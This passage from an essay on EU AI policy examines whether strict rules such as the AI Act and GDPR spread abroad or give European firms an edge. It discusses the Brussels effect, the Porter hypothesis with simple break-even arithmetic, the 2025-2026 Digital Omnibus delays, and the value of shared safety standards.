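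Yu and Shu describe Bradford's distinction between two forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, companies choose to apply European rules to all their customers. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own laws.

AI meets the last of the five conditions only in part. A chatbot company can easily show a notice in one country and not in another, as DeepSeek promised to do for visitors with Italian internet addresses. But a company can't afford to train a large model separately for each market, so a test or safeguard it adds during training is likely to apply in all of them. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is therefore more likely to spread to other countries than its rules on labels.

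If it does spread, European firms lose part of their selling point, as they do when rivals adopt the GDPR worldwide, but those rivals bear the same costs.

Critics doubt that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. Yu and Shu borrow "Brussels mirage" from the legal scholar Anna-Julia Saiger, who points out that the countries leading in AI can shape the technical standards the Act depends on. Japan, Singapore, India and others have also preferred lighter or voluntary rules. A Shanghai institute has reason to welcome a decline in European influence, but most of the criticism it collects comes from scholars in Europe. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) summarises another objection, that European rules often don't suit the economies and enforcement capacity of developing countries.

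*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) makes another criticism, that companies may follow European rules to manage legal risk rather than because they endorse European values. A firm that complies to avoid a fine has little reason to advertise where its safeguards came from, so foreign users may receive European protection without crediting Europe.

Exporting rules also differs from exporting products. Tanner and colleagues define the leading AI powers by their ability to sell technology, expand their firms and spread their rules abroad. The EU is much stronger at spreading rules than at the other two. American companies released about 73 percent of the world's leading large models in 2025 and Chinese companies 15 percent, according to Stanford University figures cited by Yu and Shu. Strict digital rules haven't displaced foreign firms inside Europe either. Google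 still has 87 percent of the European search market, and Apple and Google together hold 95 percent of the app store market, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?*.

Europe can export its AI rules to Africa without selling any AI there. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines organisations in four African countries and finds that the Act can affect them through the law itself, contracts with European customers, the evidence they need to keep European business, and pressure from supervisors or concern for their reputation. Suppose an African software company sells a recruitment tool to a German retailer. The contract may require the company to keep records and accept audits, even if the tool uses an American or Chinese model.

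The AI Act is also a weaker guarantee for foreign users than the GDPR. The GDPR binds a company established in Europe even when its customers live in Kenya. Whether the AI Act applies depends mainly on where firms sell a system or use its output. A recital quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) extends the Act to providers outside the EU if they intend their system's output to be used there. Foreign firms therefore face the same duties in the European market as European ones. A European firm that develops a system only for Kenyan customers would generally fall outside the Act, so Kenyans would benefit only when a firm sells them the same system it sells in Europe.

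European policy has started to focus more on products. The Commission's international digital strategy calls for a "Team Europe" offer that would combine European technologies into packages for partner countries, according to ECDPM's *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*. This offer could attract even customers who don't know about the AI Act.

### Costs and the Porter hypothesis

The best-known theory that strict rules can pay for themselves comes from environmental policy. In 1991, the business scholar Michael Porter suggested that well-designed pollution rules push firms to innovate, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. Pollution is often a form of waste, so a factory that has to reduce it may find a cheaper process. In a 1995 paper, he and Claas van der Linde added that firms gain a lead abroad if the rules at home anticipate what other countries will later require. They gave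 the example of Scandinavian makers of pulp-bleaching equipment, who sold it abroad as concern about pollution grew.

The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected that profitable firms would look for such savings without a law. Porter's side replied that managers overlook opportunities until something forces them to search.

Later tests supported only part of the hypothesis. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries with higher compliance costs later spent more on research but did not clearly produce more patents. In a 2011 study of about 4,200 facilities in seven wealthy countries, Paul Lanoie and colleagues found that facilities under stricter policy tended to do more environmental research, and those that did more of it tended to have better business results. However, the benefit was too small to outweigh the direct cost of the rules. Both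 studies measured averages, so some industries may have done better.

AI firms could benefit in a similar way if having to test their models led them to find faults that also annoy customers. It is less clear how data rules would save firms money, because firms often want personal data as an input, whereas they would rather not produce pollution. Regulating early also gives firms an advantage only if other countries adopt similar rules. Japan, India and Singapore have not adopted rules as strict as Europe's, so a firm that specialises in AI Act compliance may find that few foreign governments require its product.

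How many extra customers would a firm need? Let *k* be the cost of the rules as a share of total sales, *m* the profit on each extra euro of sales, and *s* the share of sales made abroad, where rivals are free of the rules. Foreign sales must then grow by

*g* = *k* / (*m* × *s*)

for the firm to break even. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR raised software firms' production costs by about 0.6 percent, which can serve as a rough value for *k*. If the firm earns 60 cents on each extra euro and makes a fifth of its sales abroad, the answer is 0.006 / (0.6 × 0.2), or 5 percent.

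A rise of 5 percent is possible. The Smart-Scan experiment gave weak evidence that users from a third country might slightly prefer European to American storage. But if only one foreign customer in five knows about the rules, that group's purchases must grow by 25 percent to produce that rise. An AI developer's costs may also be well above 0.6 percent. Unless they are much higher, the argument depends more on whether foreigners notice the rules than on the cost of compliance.

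Rules may also explain less of Europe's weakness than Vance supposed. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that American technology companies owe their success to deeper features of the American system, and points to Europe's fragmented digital market, shallower capital markets, harsher bankruptcy laws and greater difficulty in attracting foreign talent. If she is right, neither loosening nor tightening the rules would produce a European rival to OpenAI.

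### Europe loosens its rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that "regulation alone is not enough" and called for an end to "regulatory clutter". The Commission promised in its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) that cheaper compliance would itself bring "a competitive advantage to responsible businesses". This differs from the usual trust argument because the advantage comes from making the rules easier to follow.

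The changes to the AI Act went through first. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes them to late standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June 2026, about a month before the high-risk duties were due to start. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the duties now begin in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister speaking for the Council, presented the changes as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The same law also added a ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent.

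The changes to the GDPR are moving more slowly. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data but agreed to make it easier to use sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The European Parliament still had to settle its own position.

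American pressure is another possible motive, though not an official one. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told European officials that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium depended on further digital reforms, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*. The ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* argues that concessions will only make Europe more vulnerable to such pressure.

Postponing strict rules to help competitiveness is hard to reconcile with the claim that strict rules make a country more competitive. The Commission says it is cutting paperwork while keeping the protection. That fairly describes some changes, such as fewer cookie banners, but delaying the high-risk duties by 16 months or more also delays the protection. The delay shows that officials expect the costs to arrive before any benefits, though they could be wrong.

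The expected savings are small. The European Commission expects its digital package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (*Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions*, 2025). Over four years, that is about €1.25 billion a year, or less than €3 per EU resident. Berjon puts the savings from all the Commission's simplification packages at about 0.07 percent of the EU's GDP. He expects several of the data changes to favour large foreign companies, whose lawyers can handle new uncertainty better than small firms can.

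The retreat may also weaken any trust the rules had earned. A guarantee attracts customers only if they expect the government to keep it, and the EU changed the date for these rules five weeks before they were due to apply. European firms that had already paid to comply lost some of the advantage they were supposed to gain by complying early.

### Scandals, institutional buyers and shared standards

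Defenders of strict rules can reply that ordinary sales figures will not show the benefit of avoiding a disaster. Suppose a scandal would cost a country's AI firms a fifth of a year's sales, and a law cuts the yearly chance of a scandal from 5 to 2 percent. The law is then worth 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6 percent of sales a year, which matches the cost assumed above. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the example shows only that a modest reduction in risk could cover the cost of the rules.

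However, a country's own law may not protect its firms if the disaster happens elsewhere. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German government shut its oldest nuclear reactors and sped up the closure of the rest, although Japanese regulators had supervised the plant. A catastrophe with an American or Chinese model could turn the public against European AI. This is a good reason for countries to agree on common safety rules, but having the strictest rules gives a country little advantage over the others.

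Strict rules could also matter more to organisations than to individuals. Hospitals and banks read contracts, and the African organisations with European customers have a reason to prefer suppliers who can document their AI. But the Pentagon wanted fewer safeguards, and the American order against DeepSeek was based on who made the model. The Commission's action plan recommends a "European preference" in public purchasing for critical sectors, which would help European firms whether or not their products were safer. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) warns that rules designed to favour local developers may breach trade law and reduce trust between nations. She finds that such policies mostly help countries that already have the largest technology firms, so they would not favour Europe over the United States.

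The best-supported answer is that shared standards open markets. Adequacy decisions have been associated with increased digital trade, and the OECD–WTO model predicts gains in world trade if all countries adopt safeguards. A common test for AI could have a similar effect if, for example, a hospital in Brazil accepted a German certificate without repeating the tests. Sellers in every country that accepted the test would benefit, so a government would gain more by persuading other countries to recognise its standard than by making it the strictest.

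The standards are not ready yet. Yu and Shu describe a European committee of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, with membership fees that tend to keep out consumer and human rights groups. Tanner and colleagues recommend different standards, which would make AI services interoperable and portable so that customers can change supplier. These could help a small European firm win business from a large American one, but they would make it just as easy for the small firm's own customers to leave.
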